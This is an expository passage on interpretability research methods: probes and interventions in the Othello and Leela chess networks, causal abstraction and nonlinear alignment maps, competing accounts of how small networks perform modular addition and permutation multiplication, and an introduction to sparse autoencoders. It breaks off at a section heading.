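The linear probe, which scores 75 per cent in the first row, may have learned almost nothing about colour. On average over a game, about half the squares are occupied, so a probe that identified every empty square and assigned each disc a colour at random would also be right about three quarters of the time.

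A network that stores discs as "own" and "opponent's" can apply one set of rules to both players, as the opening moves show. At the start, D4 and E5 are black and D5 and E4 are white. If Black plays C5, the white disc on D5 is trapped between C5 and E5 and turns black. White can now play C4, C6 or E6, each of which traps one black disc against the white disc on E4. If all the colours were swapped and it were Black's turn, the same three moves would be legal for the same reason.

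The label for a single square can change even when the disc doesn't. Here is D5 at four points in possible games:

| Moves so far | Player to move | Disc on D5 | Relative label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Black | White | Opponent's |
| C5 | White | Black | Opponent's |
| C5, C4 | Black | Black | Own |
| C5, C6, F4 | White | White | Own |

Suppose the network stores the relative label as m, which is +1 for "own" and −1 for "opponent's", and stores whose turn it is as p, which is +1 for Black and −1 for White. The disc is black when m and p have the same sign and white when they differ. A linear probe for colour computes a score am + bp + c, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The scores for the two black cases, a + b + c and −a − b + c, add up to 2c, so 2c must be positive. The scores for the two white cases, −a + b + c and a − b + c, also add up to 2c, so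 2c must be negative. No choice of a, b and c can satisfy both conditions. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by combining m and p, and a linear probe can read the relative label from m alone.

### Changing the board inside the network

To test whether the network uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the nonlinear probe classified one square differently. They then checked whether the network's predicted moves were legal on the altered board.

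For example, researchers could change D5 back to white in the position after C5. White can no longer play C6, because there is no black disc on D5 to trap. B5, D3 and F5 become legal, since each now traps a black disc against D5. C4 and E6 remain legal. No real game can reach this position, because Black's first move must turn a white disc black. If the predictions still change correctly, the network can't be relying on memory of similar games.

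Li and colleagues tested 1,000 altered boards that legal play could reach and 1,000 that it could not. For each altered board with N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves that were missing. The average number of errors was 0.12 for the reachable boards and 0.06 for the unreachable ones. Without the intervention, the averages would have been 2.68 and 2.59.

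Nanda and colleagues made the same kind of change with a single addition at each layer:

x′ = x + αd

Here x is the list of activations, d is the probe's direction for "own", "opponent's" or "empty" on the chosen square, and α sets the size of the change. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without an intervention. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02 errors.

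The hypothesis that the network tracks a board gave researchers 64 specific things to look for in activations that would otherwise have been hard to interpret, and it predicted what each intervention should do. But the usual description of an Othello board, with black and white discs, made the network's representation look more complicated than it was. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

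Neither of the first study's main tests exposed the problem. The nonlinear probe was accurate because it could convert the network's labels into colours, and the interventions based on it worked almost as well as the later ones. Li and colleagues call the internal board a world model, which *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) defines as a mapping of a world that ideally preserves its structure. Both sets of labels fit that definition, so it doesn't determine which set the network uses. One reason to favour the relative labels is that a simpler probe can read them. The network's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the input, also provide some evidence. Some heads take information only from the current player's earlier moves, and others only from the opponent's.

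### What the board leaves out

The relative labels made it easier to trace how the network computes the board. Empty squares are the simplest part, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. The attention heads in the first layer pass on which squares have appeared in the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues' probe distinguished empty from occupied squares with 76.8 per cent accuracy before these heads and 98.9 per cent after them.

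The colours are harder to explain. A person would update the board after each move, but an eight-layer network can't carry out up to 60 updates one after another. Nanda and colleagues unexpectedly found that the activations also encode which discs have just changed colour. When they subtracted the direction encoding this change for a flipped disc, the predicted moves changed roughly as they should, with 0.49 errors compared with 1.69 without the intervention. They regard this as only a hint about the computation.

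They also found that the board doesn't explain everything the network does. If the network always computed the board first, the complete board should be readable at an earlier layer than the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves were often readable first, and this became more common towards the end. This also happened when they required only 90 per cent of the board to be readable, or only the squares that made the moves legal.

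One possible explanation is that the network has simpler local rules for the endgame. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so the network may only need to check whether a square is empty and what surrounds it. Nanda and colleagues hypothesize this but don't identify the rules. Their interventions still worked on positions after move 30, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99, so the network was using its representation of the board late in the game, though it may also have had another way to reach the answer. A successful intervention shows that a category contributes to the output, but it doesn't measure how much of the network's behavior the category accounts for.

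### Look-ahead in a chess network

Probes of AlphaZero had suggested that a chess network looks ahead to future moves, but they couldn't show that it used the result. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* with interventions on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine similar to AlphaZero. They switched off its external search and studied only the network that proposes moves from a single position.

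A network could choose good moves without looking ahead, for instance by learning that a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually well placed. Jenner and colleagues therefore needed positions in which such simple rules probably fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not.

In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third move, counting each player's turn separately. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

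Leela is a transformer with 15 layers and a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can intervene on one square at a time. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece. They selected changes that had a large effect on Leela's choice but little effect on the weaker network's. They then used a method called activation patching, in which they ran Leela on the original position but replaced the activations for one square, at one layer, with those from the changed position.

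The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Patching it at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. If we leave out that square, the square where the first move lands and the square where the original change was made, the most important remaining square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

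One attention head in layer 12 also often carried the information from the third move's square to the first move's square, where Leela needs it to choose a move. When Jenner and colleagues zeroed the single number that controls this connection, the log odds fell by over 1.5 in more than 10 per cent of puzzles. A fall of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to about 18. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

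Other heads connect squares that are a knight, bishop or rook move apart. In the example, the rook heads could pass on what a rook would attack from h4. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the piece that would make that move from using information on the move's square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

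They also trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. It gives each square y the score

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h₁) + c

where h_y is the list of activations for that square, h₁ is the list for the square where the first move lands, and training fits U, V and c. The probe was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained copy of Leela. This result would be weak on its own, but the interventions show that the same square affects the choice of move.

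The selection of puzzles limits the conclusion. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 per cent in the original collection. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this pattern. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they didn't test whether it compares several lines of play. They also don't have a detailed account of the algorithm.

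### When the network looks ahead and still picks the wrong move

Two later studies examined the same network. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers more than one sequence of moves. How far it looks ahead depends strongly on the position.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, identified puzzles in which Leela seems to find the winning move and then discard it. They passed the activations from each layer through the network's output stage to see which move it would choose if the later layers contributed nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer chose the winning move but the final output did not. Leela solved 23,601 puzzles by similar criteria, so these failures are fairly common in difficult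 tactical positions.

Look-ahead seemed to work normally in the failed puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests, probes could still predict the future moves, and patching the squares of those moves still reduced the probability of the correct move. The effects were somewhat smaller, partly because the correct move had a lower probability to begin with. Leela's separate estimate of who is winning was also more favourable for the position after the correct move in 97 per cent of cases.

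The winning moves usually involved a sacrifice, and Leela replaced them with a quiet move 68 per cent of the time. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favour safe positions over aggressive ones. When they steered the activations against this preference, Leela chose the correct move in 71.7 per cent of the failed puzzles. This is good evidence that the preference for safety contributes to the failures. The preference is probably useful in most games, and the late layers do improve play overall. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose from 1,117 at layer 11 to 2,268 at the output.

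These results make it harder to say whether a network "uses" a category. Look-ahead raised the probability of the winning move in the failed puzzles, so it affected the output, but something else determined which move ranked first. A researcher who found the look-ahead and concluded that Leela would always take a checkmate in two would have been wrong.

### Interchange interventions

In Leela, researchers could guess where to intervene because each square has its own activations. For most hypotheses about a network, researchers have to search for where to intervene.

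Causal abstraction is a general framework for this problem. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a way to avoid "just-so" stories, explanations with no connection to the network's internal workings. The researcher writes a simple algorithm for the task, matches its variables to parts of the network, and checks whether intervening on a variable has the same effect as intervening on the matching part.

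Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task in which the input has four items and the network must compute

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)

The answer is true if both pairs match or if neither does. One possible algorithm works out whether the left pair matches, stores the result, and then checks whether the right pair gives the same result.

An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses this algorithm. For the input A, A, B, C, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is false. In a second input, D, E, F, F, the left pair doesn't match. The experimenter runs the network on the first input, but gives the part that supposedly stores the left result the value it had on the second input. Under the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the output should change to true. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share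 of such swaps that give the predicted output.

The stored result may be spread over many units, so researchers first convert the activations h into new coordinates with a reversible function φ, called an alignment map. They swap some of the coordinates and convert back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h_first), φ(h_second)))

Distributed alignment search trains φ so that the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's. The original version uses a linear φ, which rotates the activation space. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear, and Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if φ can be any reversible function.

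### Why an unrestricted map proves too much

They prove that, with no limit on φ, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, provided that four other conditions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The algorithm's variables can be assigned to parts of the network in a compatible order.

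The second and third conditions show roughly how this can happen. Since every input has its own activations, φ can act as a lookup table. For the input A, A, B, C, it can set one coordinate to "the left pair matches" and store the input's identity in the others. After the swap, the coordinates contain "the left pair doesn't match" along with the identity of the first input. The reverse map can look up the answer the algorithm requires and output activations that make the network produce it. The network passes the test even if it never compares the left pair, because φ has already encoded the result of that comparison.

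Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps to see whether this also happens in practice. On the equality task, a nonlinear map was almost perfectly accurate at every layer of a small trained network. A linear map did much worse at the third layer than at the earlier ones, which on its own might suggest that the result is stored mainly in the earlier layers. On untrained networks, the most complex map still scored over 80 per cent.

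They found an even stronger effect in language models that had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm stores the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose between them. With a nonlinear map, this algorithm matched untrained Pythia models of every size with 100 per cent accuracy, even though these models could not do the task. Random weights can preserve the information in the input, as the probing studies had found, and the map could use that information to produce the match.

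Not every algorithm passed. One that stores the first item and then computes the answer directly scored about 50 per cent on the equality task even with the nonlinear map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their map. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it.

### Limiting the map

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is informative only with assumptions about how networks store information. If a researcher has good reason to think a network stores a variable linearly, they should use a linear map and state the assumption. Otherwise they have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do this. Researchers had the same problem when choosing the size of a probe.

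The linear map gave more believable results in the language models. While the largest model was being trained, the map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to 100 per cent only at the end. Sutter and colleagues tend to see this as support for linear storage, but say they can't justify the inference formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so it may have learned part of the task too.

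This criticism applies less directly to the Othello and Leela experiments. Nanda and colleagues fitted their directions to the state of the board and never trained them to produce the right moves after an intervention. Jenner and colleagues copied activations from another run of the network, without fitting a map. In both cases the network's response was a real test of the hypothesis, whereas distributed alignment search trains its map on the kind of result the map is meant to predict.

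Testing on new data can expose some of these false matches. When Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. In their main language-model experiments, the new test sentences used the same names as the training sentences, and the map scored perfectly on untrained models.

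## Small networks whose computation can be checked

With a large network, researchers can test an explanation on only a sample of inputs, and they have no independent way to find out how the network works. Small networks make both problems easier because researchers can run them on every possible input, read all their weights, and train them on tasks that mathematicians fully understand. Even so, three teams studying the same kind of small network in 2023 and 2024 gave three different accounts of how it works.

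### Adding on a circle

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small transformers that had learned to add in this way on a clock with 113 hours. The networks first memorised the training examples and only much later began to get new ones right, a pattern called "grokking".

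They concluded that the network turns addition into rotation. It gives each number a an angle ωa on a circle, where ω = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents the number by the cosine and sine of that angle. Identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb,

then give the position of the sum. Each possible answer c gets a score proportional to

cos ω(a + b − c),

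which is highest when c is correct. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the answer 2 to the sum 8 + 6 scores cos 0° = 1, while 3 scores cos 30° = 0.87. The network adds up the scores for several values of k, and only the correct answer scores highly on all of them. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by analysing the weights and activations and by removing particular frequencies.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), found that similar networks often use a different algorithm. They called the rotation method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. In the Pizza algorithm, the network places a and b on the circle as before but then works from the point halfway between them. The score becomes

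|cos ω(a − b)/2| cos ω(a + b − c).

The first factor causes trouble when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 8 and 2 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3, although the sums are 10 and 0. The network has to compensate by using other values of k. Zhong and colleagues found that networks switch sharply between the two algorithms as their width and the strength of their attention vary. Both algorithms start from the same circle, so finding sines and cosines in a network doesn't show which algorithm it uses.

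Clock and Pizza networks may not use two different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders.

A poor choice of mathematics can make a simple computation look complicated. Networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a much messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to the use of frequencies suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition if we write the numbers as powers of the same number. Modulo 7, for example, 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. Adding the exponents gives 8, which is 2 on a six-hour clock, so the product is 3², or 2. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 6 × 5 = 30 leaves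 a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. When the paper's analysis put the numbers in the order of their exponents, the network needed only a few frequencies. The Othello network had looked complicated for a similar reason until researchers relabelled the discs.

### Permutations, cosets and representations

The three accounts concern a harder task, multiplying permutations. A permutation of the numbers 1 to 5 sends each number to one of the five, with no two going to the same one. For example, the permutation written 23154 sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 1, 4 to 5 and 5 to 4. Multiplying two permutations means applying the left one and then the right one. In 23154 × 15342, 1 goes to 2 and then to 5, and the whole product is 53124. The opposite order gives 24153.

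The 120 permutations of five numbers form the group S5. In a group, any two elements have a product, one element changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one. The 24 permutations that send 1 to itself form a subgroup, because applying any two of them in succession still sends 1 to itself.

Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a coset. For example, the 24 permutations of the numbers 1 to 5 that keep 1 in place form a subgroup. Following each of them with a swap of 1 and 5 gives the 24 permutations that send 1 to 5, and other swaps give those that send 1 to 2, 3 or 4. The cosets therefore sort all 120 permutations by where they send 1. If we instead start with the subgroup that keeps 5 in place and do the swap first, the cosets sort the permutations by which number they send to 5.

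A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their product. The simplest useful one for S5 is the sign, a single number that is +1 if the permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. In the example above, 23154 takes three swaps and 15342 takes one, so both have sign −1. Their product takes four swaps, so its sign is +1, which equals (−1) × (−1).

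We can also describe a permutation of five numbers by a 5 × 5 matrix. Each row stands for one number and has a 1 in the column for the position that number moves to, with 0s elsewhere. These matrices form a representation too. They all leave a list of five equal numbers unchanged, so we can set that direction aside and describe each permutation by a 4 × 4 matrix. These smaller matrices form the standard representation. S5 has seven representations that can't be broken down further, including one that assigns the number 1 to every permutation.

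### The case for matrix multiplication

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks multiply permutations by multiplying these matrices. If ρ(a) is the matrix for a, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Convert the inputs a and b to ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c.

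The trace of a matrix is the sum of the entries on its diagonal. Here it is highest when c = ab, because c⁻¹ then undoes ab. The Clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos ω(a + b − c).

The network they studied most closely had a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on the left permutation to a number that depends on the right one, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This last operation is called ReLU. Chughtai and colleagues offered four lines of evidence that the network uses their algorithm:

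- The traces for the sign and standard representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. Those for the other representations explained none.
- The same two representations explained almost all the variation in the input weights and 94 per cent of it in the output weights.
- The researchers could recover the matrices ρ(ab) from the hidden layer almost exactly. Of the 128 neurons, 119 belonged to the standard representation and 7 to the sign, and the other 2 were always off.
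- Removing the standard representation's ρ(ab) from the hidden layer raised the network's error (its "loss") from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Random guessing would give about 4.8. Removing ρ(a) and ρ(b) from the same layer made no difference.

The paper reports similar evidence in networks trained on six other groups, and in transformers as well as simpler designs. However, ρ(ab) explained only 11 per cent of the variation in the standard neurons, while ρ(a) and ρ(b) explained 77 per cent. The paper also doesn't fully explain how neurons that can only add two numbers and apply ReLU would multiply 4 × 4 matrices.

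### A neuron that detects where 1 goes

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained 128 networks of the same design on S5 and another 100 on S6, the permutations of six numbers. They too noticed the representations first, but then they found a neuron whose values before ReLU were nearly constant on each coset of a 20-member subgroup.

To see how common this was, they compared every neuron with all 156 subgroups of S5 or all 1,455 of S6. For a subgroup H, they calculated

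C_H = (sum of the variances within each coset) / (variance over the whole group),

which is 0 if the neuron's value is constant on each coset. More than 99.2 per cent of neurons scored below 1 for some subgroup, and most of those scored below 0.000001. This was a template search with an unusually good list. It contained every subgroup, so it couldn't miss one in the way that Network Dissection could miss a texture that nobody had labelled.

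In one of their examples, such a neuron detects whether the product sends 1 to 5. The table gives the neuron's two inputs for each number k.

| k | Left value, if the left permutation sends 1 to k | Right value, if the right permutation sends k to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

The product sends 1 to 5 only if the left permutation sends 1 to some number and the right permutation sends that number to 5. Both values then come from the same row, and they cancel. In 23154 × 15342, the left permutation sends 1 to 2 and the right one sends 2 to 5, so the total is 2 − 2 = 0. In the opposite order, the left permutation sends 1 to 1 and the right one sends 4 to 5, so the total is 4 + 2 = 6, and the product sends 1 to 2 instead.

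If the left permutation sends 1 to k and the right one sends m to 5, the total is 2(m − k), which is 0 only when m = k. But ReLU also turns negative totals into 0. Of the 25 combinations of k and m, 10 give a positive output and 15 give 0, although the product sends 1 to 5 in only 5 of those 15. Adding a second neuron with the signs reversed fixes this, because one of the two is active whenever the total isn't 0.

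When such a neuron is active, the product cannot send 1 to 5, and the output weights lower the scores of the 24 permutations that do. Other neurons do the same for the other 24 combinations of a starting number and a destination. Any wrong answer sends at least two numbers to the wrong place, so some of these neurons will lower its score, but none of them lowers the score of the right answer.

### Why the evidence fitted both accounts

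A network made of coset neurons would pass most of the tests that Chughtai and colleagues used. The left value in the example depends only on where the permutation sends 1, so it is a weighted sum of the entries in one row of the permutation's 5 × 5 table. The five weights (4, 2, 0, −2 and −4) add to 0, so the neuron lies entirely within the standard representation. The input weights would therefore contain that representation even if the network never multiplied two matrices.

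The output scores don't distinguish between the accounts either. The trace of the 5 × 5 table for abc⁻¹ counts how many numbers ab and c send to the same place, and the standard representation's trace is one less. For ab = 53124 and c = 53142, the count is 3. Stander and colleagues argue that the network counts the cosets that contain both ab and c. For the subgroups that keep one number in place, the two counts are equal.

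The recovered matrices may have a similar explanation. Whether ab sends 1 to 5 is one entry in the table for ab, so neurons that detect cosets provide information about that table. Both explanations involve the same weights, so removing those weights would do damage under either one. Stander and colleagues looked for the matrix multiplication itself and found no evidence of it, except for the sign, where the matrices are single numbers.

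They also found a pattern that the matrix account doesn't explain. Neurons that detect the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81. For neurons that use different subgroups of the same type, such as the subgroup that keeps 1 in place and the subgroup that keeps 2 in place, the correlation was about 0, even though these neurons often share a representation. The network seems to use cosets, rather than representations, as its units of computation.

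### Interventions that another algorithm also passes

Stander and colleagues then tested the coset account with interventions, using ideas from causal abstraction. If the network depends on the left and right values cancelling, it should still work when the signs of both are reversed but fail when only one is. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should improve performance, because a single neuron could then detect a coset without a partner. All three predictions held. They considered the absolute-value result especially strong evidence, since the matrix account gives no reason to expect it.

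In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing only 0, so these networks can't be using the coset algorithm. The figures show average accuracy.

| Change to the network | S5 (Stander and colleagues) | Addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
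|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right input weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the left values only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both left and right values | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that averages +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had the same kind of effect on both groups. Wu and colleagues explain the absolute-value result by writing ReLU(s) as (s + |s|)/2. In these networks, the s/2 parts cancel out across the neurons, so switching to |s| doubles the remaining |s|/2. The result is still evidence against any account that can't explain it, but it doesn't favour cosets over other algorithms. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results support it only weakly.

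### A more complete account

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and found that both earlier teams had described the individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together.

Five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space can represent the numbers 1 to 5. Each matrix in the standard representation rearranges these points as its permutation rearranges the numbers. (For permutations of four numbers, the points would be the corners of a regular tetrahedron in three-dimensional space.) Measuring the points along a single line gives each number k a height a_k. In the example neuron, the heights are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

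There is a neuron for each combination of a starting number i and a destination j. If x is the left permutation and y the right one, its total before ReLU is

a_x(i) − a_y⁻¹(j),

where x(i) is the number that x sends i to, and y⁻¹(j) is the number that y sends to j. The example neuron has i = 1 and j = 5. Apart from an overall scale, the neuron's output weight is −1 for answers that send i to j and +1/4 for all others.

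All 25 neurons use the same heights. As i and j run through the numbers 1 to 5, so do x(i) and y⁻¹(j), whatever the permutations x and y are. Every pair of permutations therefore produces the same 25 totals, only in different neurons. With the heights in the example, the correct answer always scores 10 and the best wrong answer 7.5. If a network followed this scheme exactly, testing it on one pair would establish its accuracy on all 14,400.

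The account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard representation far more often than another representation that also has 4 × 4 matrices, a question their paper had left open. The smallest set of points that the other representation's matrices rearrange has 10 members rather than 5, so the scheme needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

### Turning the explanation into a proof

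Real networks only approximate this scheme, so Wu and colleagues needed to know whether the approximation was good enough. Their test turns the explanation into a proof that the network reaches a certain accuracy:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and is as close as possible to the real one.
2. Calculate how far the correct answer's score is ahead of the best wrong answer's in the idealised network. One pair of inputs is enough.
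3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs of inputs for which the lead is greater than this possible difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

A bad explanation can produce only a weak guarantee, such as "at least 0 per cent accurate". The guarantee is still true, because the third step measures how far the explanation is from the real network.

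Running the network on every pair of inputs also establishes its accuracy, but this took 2.20 seconds on average, while the proof took 0.75 seconds. The time saved has no practical value for such a small network, but it is evidence that the explanation captures a real regularity. A list of all 14,400 answers would also predict the network's outputs perfectly, without saving any work.

The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks, but gave no guarantee for about half of the 100. Many of these failures occurred because the heights differed between neurons or because some of the 25 combinations were missing. Leaving out the networks with these problems raised the average guaranteed accuracy from 50.4 to 91.7 per cent.

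Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations. A similar proof they built for the coset account guaranteed 0 per cent in every case. The coset account could still be true, because it leaves many of the weights unspecified and the proof has to assume the worst about them. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. A weak guarantee is therefore poor evidence against an explanation, although a strong one is good evidence for it.

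Group theory supplied the mistaken idea that the networks multiply matrices, the cosets that corrected it, and the rearranged points in the latest account. Researchers had the right field of mathematics but still had to find out which of its concepts described the algorithm. All 100 networks fit both earlier descriptions, with each neuron built from a single representation and constant on cosets, including the half that Wu and colleagues can't explain. They suspect that some of these unexplained networks approximate the sum over the 25 neurons much as one might estimate an integral, which would take the explanation outside group theory.

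### A microprocessor of known design

Neuroscientists have the same problem, because they have no complete explanation of a brain to check their methods against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried popular neuroscience methods on a classic microprocessor, which engineers understand at every level. They simulated the chip running three video games and treated its transistors rather like neurons.

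In one experiment, researchers disabled a chip's transistors one at a time and tested whether it could still run three games, including *Donkey Kong*. Disabling some transistors stopped one game from starting but left the other two working. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that any program can use, and one game happened to depend on an operation that the others could do without. A researcher who didn't know the chip's design might wrongly conclude that some of its transistors are specifically for *Donkey Kong*.

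The experiment correctly identified parts that each game needed. Naming those parts after the games, which were the only categories in the experiment, would be a mistake. Jonas and Kording's other analyses also found real patterns in the chip's activity but didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) makes a similar point with a thought experiment in which a researcher examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. All the computers with display problems have a damaged video card. This shows that the card is necessary for the display, but not how the card works. The dispute over S5 had the same difficulty, since both teams could show that the weights they had identified were necessary.

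### What small networks can't show

A method's failures in small networks are a better guide to larger ones than its successes. If removing parts of a small network can't show which of two algorithms it uses, even when researchers can inspect every weight, they should be wary of relying on that method alone in a language model. These small networks were also unusually easy to study, so a method that succeeds in them may still fail in a language model. Stander and colleagues analysed only networks that had reached perfect accuracy on new examples, partly because such networks tend to be easier to interpret.

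Even a complete explanation of one network may not apply to another. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S5, varying only the random starting point, and the networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. Zhong and colleagues found that changing a network's width could change the algorithm it learned.

The proofs also depend on the set of inputs being small. They are faster than testing every pair of permutations because they do less work on each pair, but they still go through all the pairs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten pieces. A proof about such a model would have to cover huge numbers of inputs at once, which requires a regularity as exact as the symmetry of S5.

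It is also much harder to say what a language model should be computing. Multiplication in S5 has one right answer for every input, and mathematicians can list all 156 subgroups that a neuron might use. For English text, there is no complete list of the categories that might be useful to a network.

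## Searching without a list of categories

Researchers have no complete list of categories for language models, so many have turned to methods that produce categories themselves. The subclass probe did this in part, but it still needed a yes-or-no question with labelled answers. A sparse autoencoder needs only the network's activations. Barez and colleagues trace the method to research on sparse coding in the 1990s, and say that by mid-2024 researchers could apply it to models with billions of weights.

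### How a sparse autoencoder works

The superposition hypothesis explains why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things by supposing that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the directions can overlap without much confusion because only a few features are present in any one input. A list of activations x is then a sum

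x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_m f_m

where each f is a direction, each a is the strength of one feature, and most of the strengths are zero.

A sparse autoencoder tries to work out the directions and strengths from the activations alone. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

z = g(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns x into a longer list of strengths, z. In the simplest design, g is ReLU, which changes negative numbers to 0. The decoder rebuilds x from z. Each position in z is a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction. Researchers often call latents "features", but a latent is a unit of the autoencoder and may not match a feature that the network itself represents.

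Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j z_j

over a large collection of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the latents, and λ sets how much it counts.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, but the network represents three features: sport along the direction (1, 0), law along (0, 1) and cooking along (0.6, 0.8). For some text the activations are (3, 4). With λ = 0.1, here are three ways to account for them:

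| Sport | Law | Cooking | Reconstruction error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.95 | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

The first two rows rebuild the activations perfectly, and the penalty favours cooking because it needs less total strength. The third row has the lowest total, which shows that the penalty also makes the latents slightly too weak. A popular alternative, the TopK design, has no penalty and keeps only the K largest entries of z.

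The text might really have been about sports law. The autoencoder can't distinguish this case, so its output is correct only if the network tends to represent a text with few features.

Real autoencoders are much bigger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 latents for a layer with 2,304 activations in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. Between 80 and 320 latents were active at a time.

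### Known and unknown concepts

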